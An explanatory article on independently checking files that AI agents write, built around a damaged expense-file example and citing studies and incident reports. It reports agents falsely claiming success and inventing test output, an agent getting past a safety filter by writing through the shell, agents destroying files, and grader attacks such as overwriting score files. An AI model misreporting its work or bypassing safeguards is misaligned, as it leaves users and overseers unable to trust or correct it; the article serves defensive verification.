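# Independent verification of files written by AI agents

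## How an agent writes a file and how a write goes wrong

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a file editor or a command line, over many steps. A person gives it a task, and it reads files, runs commands and makes changes until it stops and reports what it did. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are the best-known kind, but people also use agents for data analysis, system administration and writing. Most of this work results in changes to files. Independent verification means examining those files to find out what happened to them, without relying on the agent's account.

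*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents mishandling files, posted between February 2024 and March 2026. Among the 207 that involved confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, writes were the most common harmful operation, at 44 percent, followed by deletions at 39 percent. Agents overwrote source files with placeholder stubs, cut files to zero bytes and replaced real data with generated data. In 68 percent of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. The reports are good evidence of the kinds of damage that occur, but they don't give a failure rate per write, because people rarely post about writes that succeed.

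The running example is an expense file, `expenses.csv`, with 1,200 rows of about 80 bytes each, or 96,000 bytes in all. An agent has to correct the category in 12 of the rows. Category names differ in length by up to 8 characters, so a correct edit can make the file up to 96 bytes longer or shorter (12 × 8, at one byte per character). The rest of the file should not change.

### From the model's output to the disk

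A language model produces text and cannot open a file. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, finds requests in the model's output, carries them out and returns the results as text. Each request is a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and its arguments. Anthropic's *Text editor tool* describes a file editor that developers can offer to the company's Claude models. The model creates a file by sending a path and the file's full text, and changes one by sending the path, the text to replace and the new text. The text the model sends to be written is the payload.

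Sometimes the agent makes no tool call. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) covers coding sessions in which small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) sometimes described a shell command instead of issuing it, or left characters out of a long file path. The paper does not report how often these errors occurred, and larger models probably make them less often.

A tool call can also break off partway through, because model output has a length limit, counted in tokens (word fragments of a few characters each), and generation stops when it reaches that limit. According to Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons*, the cut-off reply arrives as a successful response, with a field that gives the token limit as the reason for stopping. A harness that doesn't check that field could treat the fragment as the complete reply. The expense file is about 24,000 tokens long, by the rule of thumb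 of four bytes to a token. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) capped output at 16,384 tokens per turn in the harness they built for their experiments, so no model in it could have sent the full file in one call.

A payload that arrives complete may still lack content that the file should keep, because the model can only copy rows that are in its context. Fan and colleagues' harness truncated tool results to 24,000 characters, about a quarter of the expense file. In several configurations it also replaced older tool results with short stubs as a session grew, and the models rarely used the tool for retrieving the originals. A model that rewrites the file from a partial view, without reading it again, must omit or invent the rows it can't see.

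A filter may block an agent's text before it reaches the code that writes the file. *Resilient Write* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a session from April 2026 in which an agent tried to save a technical report containing a redacted API key. The key's prefix matched a safety pattern in the host tool, which dropped the text and returned no structured error. The agent sent the same text five times over about two minutes, then bypassed the filter by writing the document in pieces through the shell.

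If the payload gets through, the harness performs the write and returns a message about it. Anthropic's sample code for a replacement returns an error unless the old text occurs exactly once in the file. Otherwise, it writes the new content and returns "Successfully replaced text" without reading the file back. This message means only that the write call raised no exception, and usually, but not always, the new text is then on the disk. The documentation recommends backups and a check after each edit but leaves both to the developer.

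The error branch in that sample produces what *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) calls a clean failure. The harness refuses the write, or the write does not apply, and the agent gets an error and can retry. In a silent failure, the write takes effect wrongly and raises no error. The paper's example is an instruction to replace lines 40–52 of a file that has shifted by one line since the agent read it. The edit overwrites the wrong lines, and the agent reports success.

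The April session fits neither definition neatly. As in a clean failure, nothing on the disk was damaged, but the agent had no error to act on. When an agent in that position reports that the job is done, the result is a false success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) analysed app-task data in which 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs with a declared outcome were false successes.

Harnesses also have bugs of their own. In *Agent Read tool silently zeroes out files in external repositories* (2026), a user of the Cursor editor reported that six files the agent had only read were empty after its sessions. The largest had held 22,604 bytes. Cursor's staff replied that they knew of this class of bug, in which the editor's internal cache of file contents can get out of sync with the disk. The same kind of mismatch can mislead an agent checking its own work. In another Cursor thread, *Constantly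 failing to persist changes to disk*, the agent's read tool showed the new content while ordinary system commands still showed the old. A user of Google's Antigravity, in *Antigravity bug* (2026), found none of the new files on disk after the agent had reported them as implemented and tested.

An agent can also write to the wrong place because the same short path refers to different files in different folders. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference* for Claude Code, when a shell command moves to a folder outside the permitted ones, the harness resets the session to the project folder and appends a notice to the tool result. If the agent overlooks the notice and then writes to `expenses.csv`, the file goes in the project folder instead of the one it intended. The shell can also reinterpret a path. In one of Zhong and colleagues' reports, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted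 the user's home directory because it had not escaped the tilde.

Some harnesses guard against part of this. Fan and colleagues' version rejects any path outside the project, refuses to overwrite a file that the agent has not read in the current session, and compares a fingerprint of the contents to detect changes made by another program since that read. Such checks turn some silent failures into explicit errors, but they still allow a write to the wrong path if it is inside the project and leads to a file that the agent has already read.

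The file system sits below the harness. The simple way to replace a file is to open it for writing, which empties it, then write the new bytes and close it. A crash partway through leaves a partial file. The standard remedy is to write the new version to a temporary file and rename it over the original. According to Agyemang and colleagues, few agent tools do this.

A file can also reach the disk intact and change afterwards. In *File keeps reverting and losing all my work*, a Cursor user reported that edits kept vanishing from a Windows server. The user's final report, from January 2026, said the edits had been written correctly, but OneDrive, Microsoft's synchronisation service, had replaced them with older cloud versions within milliseconds. When an expense file is kept in a synchronised folder, the agent writes to only one of at least two copies.

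### Three ways of writing

Claude Code has one tool that creates or overwrites files, one that makes targeted edits and one that runs shell commands. Most agents have some version of all three, and the risks of a write depend on which one the agent uses.

In a whole-file rewrite, the payload is the entire new file. To correct 12 rows of the expense file, the model has to reproduce the other 1,188 as well, and it could drop or alter any of them. A targeted edit contains only the passage to change and its replacement. The model doesn't reproduce the untouched rows, so it can't miscopy them. The risk is instead in placing the edit correctly, which fails far more often with some edit formats than with others.

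The third way is a script, a short program or one-line command that the agent writes and the harness runs. Here too the unchanged rows don't pass through the model, which makes a script attractive for large files. But the agent's output is now code, so the file's new contents don't exist until the code has run. A mistake in the script can affect every file it touches.

In *Antigravity’s Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, _Z11 describes an agent that ran a Python command that opened each file for writing in the same expression that read it. Python evaluates the opening first, so each file was emptied before the command read it. About 54 source files lost their contents, many of them shrinking to a single newline byte, and Git, the version-control program, showed roughly 6,000 deleted lines. The agent truthfully reported a successful build, but the build had run before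 the command did. The account rests on one user's word, and a responder on Google's forum could not reproduce the incident, but anyone can confirm the mechanism with a scratch file and one line of Python.

Scripts also have a weaker error signal than dedicated file tools. A shell normally returns the exit status of the last command in a pipeline, so if an agent pipes a failing program's output into `tail` to shorten it, the shell reports success because `tail` succeeded. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) observed this with test commands. The project's instruction file pointed to tests that no longer existed, the test runner exited with an error, and the pipe hid the error. In 19 of 40 such runs with Anthropic's Sonnet model, the first check of the fix ran no tests. In 16 of 38 runs, the smaller Haiku model discarded the error text. The study did not look at scripts that write files,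 but the shell handles their exit codes the same way.

Claude Code's default time limit for a command is two minutes. It then moves most unfinished commands to the background and notifies the agent, but stops certain others, including any it cannot fully parse. A slow script may therefore still be changing files when the agent starts its next step, or may stop after changing only some of them.

The harness also cannot supervise a script as closely as its own tools. It implements the file editor itself and can apply rules to every call, but it receives a shell command as a string and cannot observe the command's effects. Zhong and colleagues found agents getting past a blocked write by redirecting shell output into the file.

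An agent seems more likely to write a whole file, rather than edit part of it, when its harness offers no dedicated file tools. Fan and colleagues ran four models on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. With dedicated file tools, creating or replacing whole files made up 28 to 51 percent of the models' file-writing actions. With only a shell, the share rose to between 57 and 76 percent. These counts include new files, where there is no old content to lose. The models came from Nvidia and Mistral, so the leading commercial agents may behave differently.

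### Four questions about a write

"I have updated the categories" sounds like one statement, but it answers four questions at once:

1. Did a write happen?
2. Did it reach the right file?
3. Did it keep what should stay?
4. Was the requested change correct?

Any combination of answers is possible. For example, an agent can put the right category in all 12 rows but lose a hundred other rows, or keep every row but choose the wrong categories.

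Unlike the other questions about a write, whether the change was correct depends on knowledge that may not be in any file. For example, someone who knows the expenses has to decide whether a dinner belongs under travel or client entertainment. Althoubi's checks similarly establish whether an action can take effect validly and unambiguously, not whether it was the right action. The methods in this reference mainly check whether a write happened, where it landed and what it kept, and software can determine much of that easily without knowing how an expense should be classified.

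Verification needs a baseline to compare against, which is a copy or record of the file from before the agent acted, kept where the agent cannot change it. Anthropic's sample backup function saves its copy beside the original, which helps with recovery but may leave the copy within the agent's reach. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git stores its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can overwrite or delete, and that it does not cover files the user has told it to ignore.

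### Five ways to spoil the expense file

The later sections test each kind of check against the same five failures. In each failure, the agent reports the job as done and no error has appeared.

| Failure | State of the files | One way it could come about |
|---|---|---|
| A | No write took place. `expenses.csv` still has its 12 wrong categories. | A filter drops the payload, or the model describes the edit without calling a tool. |
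| B | The last 300 rows are gone and 900 remain. | The model rewrites the file from a truncated view. |
| C | One row has vanished from the middle and 1,199 remain. | The model skips a row while copying. |
| D | One amount reads 800.00 where it used to read 200.00. | The model miscopies a digit. |
| E | A fully correct version exists at the wrong path. The original is unchanged. | A relative path resolves in another folder. |

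In B, C and D, the 12 corrections are right (assuming, for B, that all 12 rows are among the first 900), so the only damage is to content the agent had no reason to change.

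## Why the agent's own report is weak evidence

In May 2026, a developer using Google's coding agent Antigravity reviewed seven proposed file changes and clicked "Accept all". Two of the changes were new test files, of 120 and 43 lines. The agent, running on the Gemini 3 Flash model, then reported that it had built and verified the feature, and included test output showing three passing tests. *Antigravity bug* reports that the developer searched the whole disk for the two new files by name and found neither. The project's Git history did not contain them either, and no file in the project had changed in the past hour except background logs.

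The agent said that its file tools first put changes in a staging area and that nothing reaches the disk until the user accepts them. The tools return messages such as "Created file" at the staging step. If the agent's file viewer also read from the staging area, a read-back would have shown both files in place. But the agent also said that its shell commands used the real disk and that the model had invented the test output. All of this is another self-report, so the real mechanism remains unknown. The developer's account is also inconsistent, since it counts zero changes on disk but later accepts that some edits to one existing file were there. The two new files were definitely missing, but it took a search from outside the agent to establish that.

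The developer had run into two similar errors in the agent's reports within the same five days. The agent had reported a service as active while it was stuck in a restart loop, and had reported six items as written when three of them were empty stubs. The developer discovered both errors by checking the system directly.

### How often reports are wrong

One user's problems over one week can't show how common this is. Several studies from 2026 measured how well agents' reports match what happened, but each counted something different, and none measured file writes separately.

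The highest figure comes from the app-task data in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, where agents reported success in 75.8 percent of the runs they failed. The tasks come from AppWorld, a benchmark of errands in simulated e-mail, payment and shopping apps. At the end of a run, the agent writes "success" or "fail" to a database, and separate tests check whether the apps' data changed as the task required. The figure covers only two of the four agent designs in the data, because the other two always write "success". It also leaves out 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without declaring anything. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, which are all old now.

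The study also covers eight newer models on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. In 36 percent of 1,730 failed conversations, the agent ended by claiming to have completed an action, such as a refund, that had not happened. The share ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model whose reasoning tended to consist of arguments that the action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had. Such false claims occurred in nearly half of the failed airline and retail conversations but only 3 percent of the failed telecom ones, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Outside checking may therefore reduce false reports, but telecom was the only domain that had it and also differed from the others in other ways.

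Current models still overclaim on much harder work. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine models 69 long programming tasks, divided into 574 steps with a budget of two to four hours each. They graded every step with tests that were mostly hidden from the agent, sampled 2,157 attempts at these steps, and had Claude Opus 5.5 label the agents' final reports without seeing the grades. In 52 percent of failed attempts, the agent reported the step as complete and named no shortcoming. In another 26 percent, it named a specific problem but stopped anyway, usually with plenty of time left.

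Agents gave a clean report in 52 percent of the steps that failed and 73 percent of the steps that passed. A clean report is therefore a weak signal, only about 1.4 times as likely after a pass as after a failure. Across all nine models, 65 percent of steps failed, compared with 57 percent of steps with a clean report. The difference varied widely by model. With a clean report, the failure rate dropped from 43 to 26 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 51 to 38 percent for Claude Fable 5.1, but only from 86 to 82 percent for Grok 4.7.

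*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for everyday work, drawn from real coding sessions that developers had agreed to log. The study began with 339 false or unsupported claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted. About 69 percent overstated what the work had achieved. Another 13 percent misreported an observation, 12 percent gave a faulty technical explanation, and 8 percent credited evidence to the wrong object or version (some claims fell into two groups). In one session, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the main repository, but the pull request tracked a branch in a contributor's copy. Much as in failure E in the expense example, the agent had done the work but put it in the wrong place.

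The researchers then annotated a separate random sample of 435 reports. Of these, 162 (37 percent) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 contained two or more. The count includes claims that merely went beyond the evidence, so the share of reports with a flatly false statement must be lower.

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) found a lower rate with a stricter test. They had coding agents build other AI agents, then compared the coding agents' final reports with the session records. In 6 of 42 reports on agents built from scratch, and 3 of 19 on agents tuned toward a target, the coding agent claimed a completion that the records contradicted. The records never contradicted an admission of partial failure. The sample is small, but it suggests that an agent's admission of partial failure deserves more trust than its claim of completion.

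| Study | What it counted | Result | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, AppWorld | Failed runs with a declared outcome | 76% declared success | Errands in simulated apps |
| The same study, tau2-bench | Failed conversations | 36% asserted an action that had not happened | Customer service |
| Zeng and colleagues | Failed steps | 52% reported complete, no shortcoming named | Long programming tasks |
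| Yang and colleagues | All sampled reports | 37% had a false or unsupported claim | Everyday coding |
| Wang and colleagues | Final reports | 9 of 61 claimed a completion the records contradict | Building AI agents |

These rates are for task completion or for reports in general, so none of them should be read as the chance that a reported file write didn't happen. A programming step can fail its tests even when every file is on the disk exactly as the agent intended. In Yang and colleagues' collection of admitted problems, only 13 of the 339 claims misstated whether or when an action had taken place, or what it had changed. Far more often, the agent had done something real but claimed too much for it. Of the four questions about a write, reports are therefore probably most reliable on "did a write happen?", although users may also be slow to notice a write that never occurred.

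The agent's report is even weaker evidence of what the write preserved. All five rates count only claims, and an agent that has lost 300 rows of the expense file normally won't mention them. The report "I corrected the category in 12 rows" is true in failures B, C and D, so a study of unfaithful claims would mark it as faithful.

### What makes a check independent

A check is independent of the agent when its evidence, execution and causes of error are all separate from the agent's. Many checks meet only one or two of these conditions and look more convincing than they are.

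The agent's report, the payload and the tool's success message can all look right while the disk holds something else. A check based on separate evidence therefore examines the file on the disk, along with the baseline. Under the end-to-end argument, a principle from network design, data transfers need a similar check.

Separate execution means that another process runs the check, using code the agent didn't write, and the result reaches the user without passing through the agent. The Antigravity tests failed the last condition, since the developer saw their output only in the agent's write-up. Even when the output is genuine, the agent may leave out part of it. In one of Yang and colleagues' sessions, an agent ran a code checker, filtered its output down to "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." and reported that everything was clean. That line showed only that the check had run,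 and a later run found a formatting error.

Whatever misled the agent should not also mislead the check, but this is hard to arrange. Tests that an agent writes for itself often fail this requirement because they rely on the same interpretation of the task. Zeng and colleagues describe a run in which Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the arguments of a mail command to match a test it had written, even though this contradicted the specification in its workspace. In runs that passed the same steps, agents tended to compare their work with something external, such as an official test suite or the behaviour of the original program.

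The expense file shows why a check needs this third part. In failure B, the agent has seen only the first 900 rows and believes they are the whole file. Suppose it writes a script to confirm that the file has 900 rows, and a separate program runs that script on the real disk. The check still passes, even though the evidence and the execution are now separate from the agent.

The cost of shared causes can be worked out. Suppose two checks each miss a share m of damaging errors. Score each check 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, so that each score has mean m and variance m(1 − m). The correlation r between the scores is the probability that both checks miss, less m², divided by m(1 − m). Rearranged, this gives the joint miss rate:

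P(both miss) = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

If each check misses 10 percent of errors (m = 0.1) and their misses are uncorrelated (r = 0), the two together miss 1 percent. They miss 5.5 percent when r = 0.5 and 10 percent when r = 1, at which point the second check adds nothing. The second check catches 90 percent of the errors that the first misses when r = 0, but only 45 percent when r = 0.5. For the pair to miss only 1 percent at r = 0.5, each check would have to miss only about 2 percent. Replacing one check with a less closely related one will often be easier than cutting both miss rates to about a fifth.

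The value of r depends on the kind of error as well as on the checks. If an agent misunderstood which rows to change, it will probably repeat the misunderstanding when it checks its work, and r is close to 1. If the disk was full, the agent might well notice on a second look, provided that it reads the disk. To estimate r for a pair of checks, one can plant known errors in copies of a file and count how many get past each check and how many get past both.

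### What a second model adds

A common remedy is to have a second language model judge whether the agent finished the task. The second model starts without the agent's history, so it hasn't picked up the agent's assumptions, and it can assess meaning, which a byte comparison can't. Its independence depends mostly on what it is given to read.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* had five models judge transcripts of tau2-bench conversations under five different prompts. It scored them by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random true one. A coin flip scores 0.5, a perfect judge scores 1, and the best combination of model and prompt reached 0.64. In a further test, giving three of the judges the full task specification made no real difference.

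The judges seem to have taken confident language as evidence. In a comparison of three of them, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3, each rated conversations that ended with a claim of success as more complete than those that ended with an admission of failure. The gap was 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not the agent had done the task. The three models come from different companies, so choosing a judge from another developer would not have removed the bias. Withholding the agent's closing message helped four of the five judges, but only a little. Sonnet, the best of them, rose from 0.58 to 0.64.

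The study also reports that judges did no better on AppWorld, with a best score of 0.54, but that result means less than it appears to. The test compared false successes with honest failures and asked judges whether the agent had completed its task. The right answer was "no" in both groups, so a perfect judge would have treated them alike and scored about 0.5.

A much simpler program did better than the judges. It learned from labelled examples which words and phrases tend to appear in false successes. When each method could flag 10 percent of tau2-bench conversations for human review, the program caught 72 percent of the false successes and the best judge caught 13 percent. Half of the program's flags were false alarms, and it needs new training examples for each kind of work. It also still infers the state of the world from text. Rewording honest admissions of failure to sound confident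 changed the verdict in 20 to 25 percent of cases, for the program and the judges alike. Such inference is seldom necessary with files, since an ordinary command can show whether `expenses.csv` changed.

Models make better judges when they have to check specific claims against specific records. Yang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to build a detector that breaks a report into claims and compares each with the log of commands and results. It caught 87 percent of the unfaithful claims and was right about 91 percent of the claims it flagged. When the same model was given the same log and simply asked to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60 percent and was right about 79 percent of those it flagged. The newer model and different task may explain most of the improvement over the June study's judges, but they can't explain the gap between these two methods, because both used GPT-6 Astra on the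 same reports.

A detector that checks an agent's claims against the log can miss a file change that the log doesn't record. If a tool returned a success message and a synchronisation service then restored the old file, the log would still support the agent's claim, and the detector should accept it. One disagreement in the study was over whether a command's success is enough to show that a file exists. An agent had reported that an install command created a certain file. The log showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the command succeeded, but nobody had looked for the file afterwards. The human annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file, but the detector flagged it. The study counts the flag as a false alarm, but it was appropriate for someone who needs to know that the file exists, because the log contained no direct check.

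A second model is most useful when it gets the current file and the baseline but not the agent's report. Its evidence is then separate from the agent's, and so is its execution if another process starts it and passes on its verdict. It may still make the same mistakes as the agent for the same reasons. A second model or a human reviewer can read an ambiguous instruction the same way the agent did, or miss the same changed digit among 1,200 rows.

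### Telling the agent to check, or having the harness do it

The simplest intervention is to tell the agent in the prompt to verify its work. Wang and colleagues tried a demanding version of this, telling a coding agent to invent at least six test cases, run the system it was building on them from start to finish, and inspect the results. On a document-translation task, the average score rose from 39 to 49 out of 100, a gain within the variation between runs. On a task that turns documents into slides, it rose from 30 to 31, although scores varied less between runs. With three runs per condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, but the instruction clearly didn't solve the problem.

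Agents also don't reliably follow such instructions. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 tasks involving files, documents and the command line, under a set of 41 rules. One file rule required the agent to read a file or list a folder before writing, and another required it to read the file again afterwards. With the rules only in its prompt, an agent running on Gemini 3 Flash broke at least one of them in 21 of the 43 tasks. In one task, it made only two tool calls, one to fetch a list of experiment results and one to write a CSV file. It didn't look at the template already in the folder or read the new file back. The other three models broke at least one rule in 19 to 25 tasks, and the strongest of them, Claude Opus 4.6, did so in 19.

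Adding a judge helped only partly. In one comparison, the model that drove the agent also judged each tool call before it ran, and the number of tasks with a broken rule fell to between 6 and 16. Such a judge can block a write if the agent has not read the file first, but it cannot make the agent read the file afterwards, because no rule has yet been broken at the time of the write.

Soteria, built by He and colleagues, moves enforcement into software. The model first writes a plan in a small formal language, and a verifier checks that every path through the plan obeys the rules, including the rule that a read must follow each write. While the agent works, a monitor compares each tool call with the log of earlier ones and blocks any call that would break a rule. At the end, it checks for duties the agent hasn't carried out. Agents running under Soteria broke no rules, whichever model they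 used.

The effect on the work itself was mixed. He and colleagues report that Soteria raised task success to 1.7 times that of the best alternative, averaged over three benchmarks, but they count a task as a success only if the agent also broke no rule. For the 43 file tasks, their percentages convert to these counts:

| Model | Completed, rules in prompt only | Of these, no rule broken | Completed under Soteria |
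|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5 | 1 | 5 |

Opus 4.6 drops from 13 to 8 when all finished tasks count, but rises from 5 to 8 when tasks with unchecked writes are excluded. These counts are small and each comes from a single run, so neither change is precise.

Soteria's file rule only requires the agent to read the same path a second time. It doesn't require comparing the contents with anything, so the agent still judges whether they are correct. In failure B, an agent could rewrite the expense file, read back 900 rows, find what it expected and finish without breaking the rule.

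Ordinary software can also make that judgement. Claude Code and some other harnesses support hooks, commands that the harness runs automatically at set points, such as after each file edit or when the agent is about to finish. A hook could count the rows in `expenses.csv` and return an error if there are not 1,200, which would expose failures B and C without relying on the model's judgement. A hook attached only to the file editor won't run when the agent changes the file through a shell command, so a check at the end of the task is safer. The result should also go to a log that the user reads, because an agent that receives the error may ignore it or explain it away. In one of Zeng and colleagues' runs, the agent's own type checker flagged 11 methods, the agent judged them acceptable, and the step failed.

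### Keeping the checker and the baseline out of reach

A check doesn't help if the agent can change it. When Zeng and colleagues designed their benchmark, they attacked their own graders to see how a dishonest submission could pass. In one attack, a background process overwrote the file that held the score, and the step passed. In another, a planted copy of a standard testing component reported every test as passing. Another submission found the expected answers on the disk and passed 62 of 133 cases by reading them. The designers made these attacks themselves, so the results show what write access makes possible but not how often agents do this.

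Accidents alone justify the same precautions. If the baseline is `expenses_backup.csv` in the same folder, a script that rewrites every CSV file there will change both copies. An agent trying to be helpful could also update the backup after its edit. In failure C, the file and the backup would then both have 1,199 rows, and a comparison would find no difference. An agent told to make a failing check pass could do so even more directly by editing the check.

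The benchmark's final design carries over well to ordinary files. After the agent stops, the system copies its workspace into a separate container and grades the copy there. The agent's code runs in that container under an account that can't write the score or read the expected answers, and the grader shuts down any leftover processes before it computes the result. A check that fails to run counts as a failure, so an agent gains nothing by breaking it. This rule is easy to forget in a homemade script, where a comparison that crashes can produce no output, just like one that finds no differences.

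A modest version would be enough for the expense file. Before the task, the user copies the file to a place where the agent's account has no write permission. Afterwards, a script under a different account compares the two versions and sends the result directly to the user. The agent can be allowed to read the copy, since that could help it restore a lost row and can't weaken the comparison. Hidden test answers are different, because an agent that can read them can reproduce them without doing the work.

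## Checking that the file exists, in the right place, at a plausible size

The quickest comparison with a baseline uses the file system's record of each file's path, size in bytes and last modification time, so no files need to be opened. Comparing lists of these records from before and after the task shows which files appeared, disappeared or changed. This can't show whether the contents are right, but it works the same way for a spreadsheet, a photograph or a program.

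### Listing the files before and after

On most Linux systems, one command makes the list:

```
find /home/ana -printf '%p\t%y\t%s\t%T@\t%l\n' | sort > /var/audit/before.txt
```

The check lists everything under the user's home folder, with each item's path, type (file, folder or link), size and modification time and, for a link, the path it leads to. The output goes to a folder that the agent's account can't write to. The `stat` command gives the same details on a Mac, as does PowerShell's `Get-ChildItem` on Windows.

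The user should also write down beforehand what the task ought to change. In the expense file task, one file should change by at most 96 bytes, and no file should appear or disappear. Without that note, the user can easily mistake an unexpected difference for part of the job.

Once the agent has stopped, the user runs the command again from a separate terminal and compares the two lists with `diff`. The agent's own file viewer isn't reliable enough for this, because it may show a cached copy instead of what is on the disk. A script that the harness moved to the background may still be writing after the agent's final message, so the user should wait for such processes to end before listing the files. In a synchronised folder, the user should list the files again a few minutes later, in case the cloud service has restored an old version. If the agent worked in a container or on a remote machine,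 the list has to come from the disk where the user will open the file.

An unchanged modification time is strong evidence that nothing wrote to the file, and it exposes failure A. A new time shows only that some program wrote something, possibly the same bytes as before. Programs can also set the time themselves, so copying with `cp -p` or unpacking an archive can put an old date on new content. Linux and macOS keep a second timestamp for the last change to a file's contents or metadata, which ordinary programs can't set to a chosen date. Adding `%C@` to the format above includes it.

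For the five failures in the expense example, the second listing would look like this. The sizes leave out the small net change from the 12 corrections.

| Failure | What the second listing contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A. No write | Old modification time, 96,000 bytes | Caught by the time |
| B. Last 300 rows gone | New time, 72,000 bytes | Caught by the size, down 25% |
| C. One row gone | New time, 95,920 bytes | Missed, since 80 bytes is within the normal range |
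| D. One digit wrong | New time, 96,000 bytes | Missed |
| E. Wrong path | Old time on the original, and a new `expenses.csv` in another folder | Caught by the path |

### Where a path leads

If the listing covered only the original file, failure E would look the same as failure A, because in both cases the file exists and its modification time hasn't changed. The user would know that the edit was missing but not that a finished version was in another folder. A wider listing would show the second file.

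To compare locations reliably, the user needs the resolved path, which is the full path after the system has worked out any relative parts and followed any symbolic links. The command `realpath expenses.csv` prints it. If two different paths lead to the same file through a symbolic link, `realpath` prints the same result for both.

Links cause a subtler version of failure E. Suppose `expenses.csv` in the user's folder is a symbolic link, a small file that points to the real one on a shared drive. A tool that saves by writing a temporary file and renaming it over the old path may replace the link instead of the real file. The user sees the corrected file at the usual path, but colleagues on the shared drive still see the old categories. In the listing, the entry's type changes from link to file.

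A missing folder can do more damage than a misplaced file. On 21 July 2025, the product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. According to Gupta's analysis, as reported in WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), the command to create the subfolder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. The Windows move command renames a file if the destination doesn't exist, so each file took the same new name and overwrote the one before it, until only the last was left. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* lists only this article, so the explanation rests on Gupta's analysis and the session log he posted.

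Gupta pointed out that the agent never checked whether the folder had been created. Testing for a folder at that path before the first move would have prevented the loss. A listing made afterwards couldn't have saved the files, but it would have shown that every original was missing and that there was one ordinary file where the folder should have been.

The same thing happened to a Cursor user through a different mistake. *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)* reports that the agent wrote a renaming script for bash but ran it in zsh, where the variable that should have held part of each new name was empty. All 883 images received the same name, and only one file, of about 50 KB, survived. That is a plausible size for an image, so a size check on the surviving file would have passed. A file count would have revealed the loss. The folder also held about 250 images that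 the agent was told to leave alone, and the total fell from about 1,130 to about 250. Cursor's reply recommended printing all the planned renames first and checking that no two files share a destination.

### How much shrinkage is too much

The simplest size check looks for files of zero bytes. It would have missed many of the source files in the Antigravity case that _Z11 reported in July 2026, because they still held a single newline byte. Relative shrinkage is a better measure:

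shrinkage = (size before − size after) / size before

A 4,000-byte source file reduced to one byte has shrunk by 99.98 percent, which any sensible threshold would flag. _Z11 asked Google for such a safeguard, an automatic stop when many source files suddenly become empty or shrink abnormally.

Modification times would also have shown that the last successful build predated the damage. If the build writes its output to `build.log`, then `find src -newer build.log` lists every source file modified since. If it lists any, the build has to run again before its result counts. This check mattered more because the editor's Undo did nothing and gave no error. _Z11 had to restore the project from Git and lost the uncommitted work.

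Size can be measured in bytes or in lines. Byte counts are affected by harmless changes, such as a switch from Unix to Windows line endings, which adds one byte per line. In the expense file that comes to 1,200 bytes, more than twelve times the largest change a correct edit can make. Line counts don't have this problem, and they would reveal failure C, where 1,200 lines become 1,199. But they don't show losses within a line, so a data file saved as one long line gives the same count whatever disappears from it. In a CSV file, a quoted field can contain a line break, so counting records is more reliable than counting lines.

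The right threshold depends first on the task. A log that an agent only adds to should never shrink, so the loss of a single byte should trigger an alarm. When an agent replaces a known number of fields, the limit on the size change can be calculated in advance, like the 96 bytes here. It is harder to set a limit for reorganising source code, because a file may legitimately lose half its length when a function moves elsewhere. But the total size of the folder should stay roughly the same, so it makes sense to check that total and the number of files that shrank sharply. A new file has no earlier size, so the best available comparison may be with similar files in the same folder.

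The right threshold for shrinkage also depends on the file type. Word and Excel files are compressed archives whose size depends partly on the program that saved them, so a save can noticeably change the size even when the contents stay the same. A threshold of one percent would probably cause many false alarms for these files. If the project has a Git history, the user can check how much each type of file shrank in past correct edits of the same kind, and set the threshold just above that.

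Different thresholds would work as follows for the expense file. The count of lost rows assumes that the 12 corrections leave the file's overall length unchanged.

| Flag the file if it shrinks by more than | Lost rows that can slip through | Can a correct edit be flagged? | Failure B | Failure C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bytes | 0 | Yes, if the new names are shorter overall | Caught | Caught |
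| 96 bytes (0.1%) | 1 | No | Caught | Missed |
| 960 bytes (1%) | 12 | No | Caught | Missed |
| 9,600 bytes (10%) | 120 | No | Caught | Missed |
| 28,800 bytes (30%) | 360 | No | Missed | Missed |

The 96-byte threshold is clearly the best of these, but the user can set it only because the task is so well defined. It catches failure C only if the corrections shorten the file by more than 16 bytes. The user can do better by asking the agent for a list of its 12 replacements and adding up the differences in length. If they add 14 bytes, the file should be exactly 96,014 bytes long, and a missing row would leave it 80 bytes short. The agent's list only predicts the size, which the user then checks against the file on disk. This check still misses failure D, because 800.00 is as long as 200.00.

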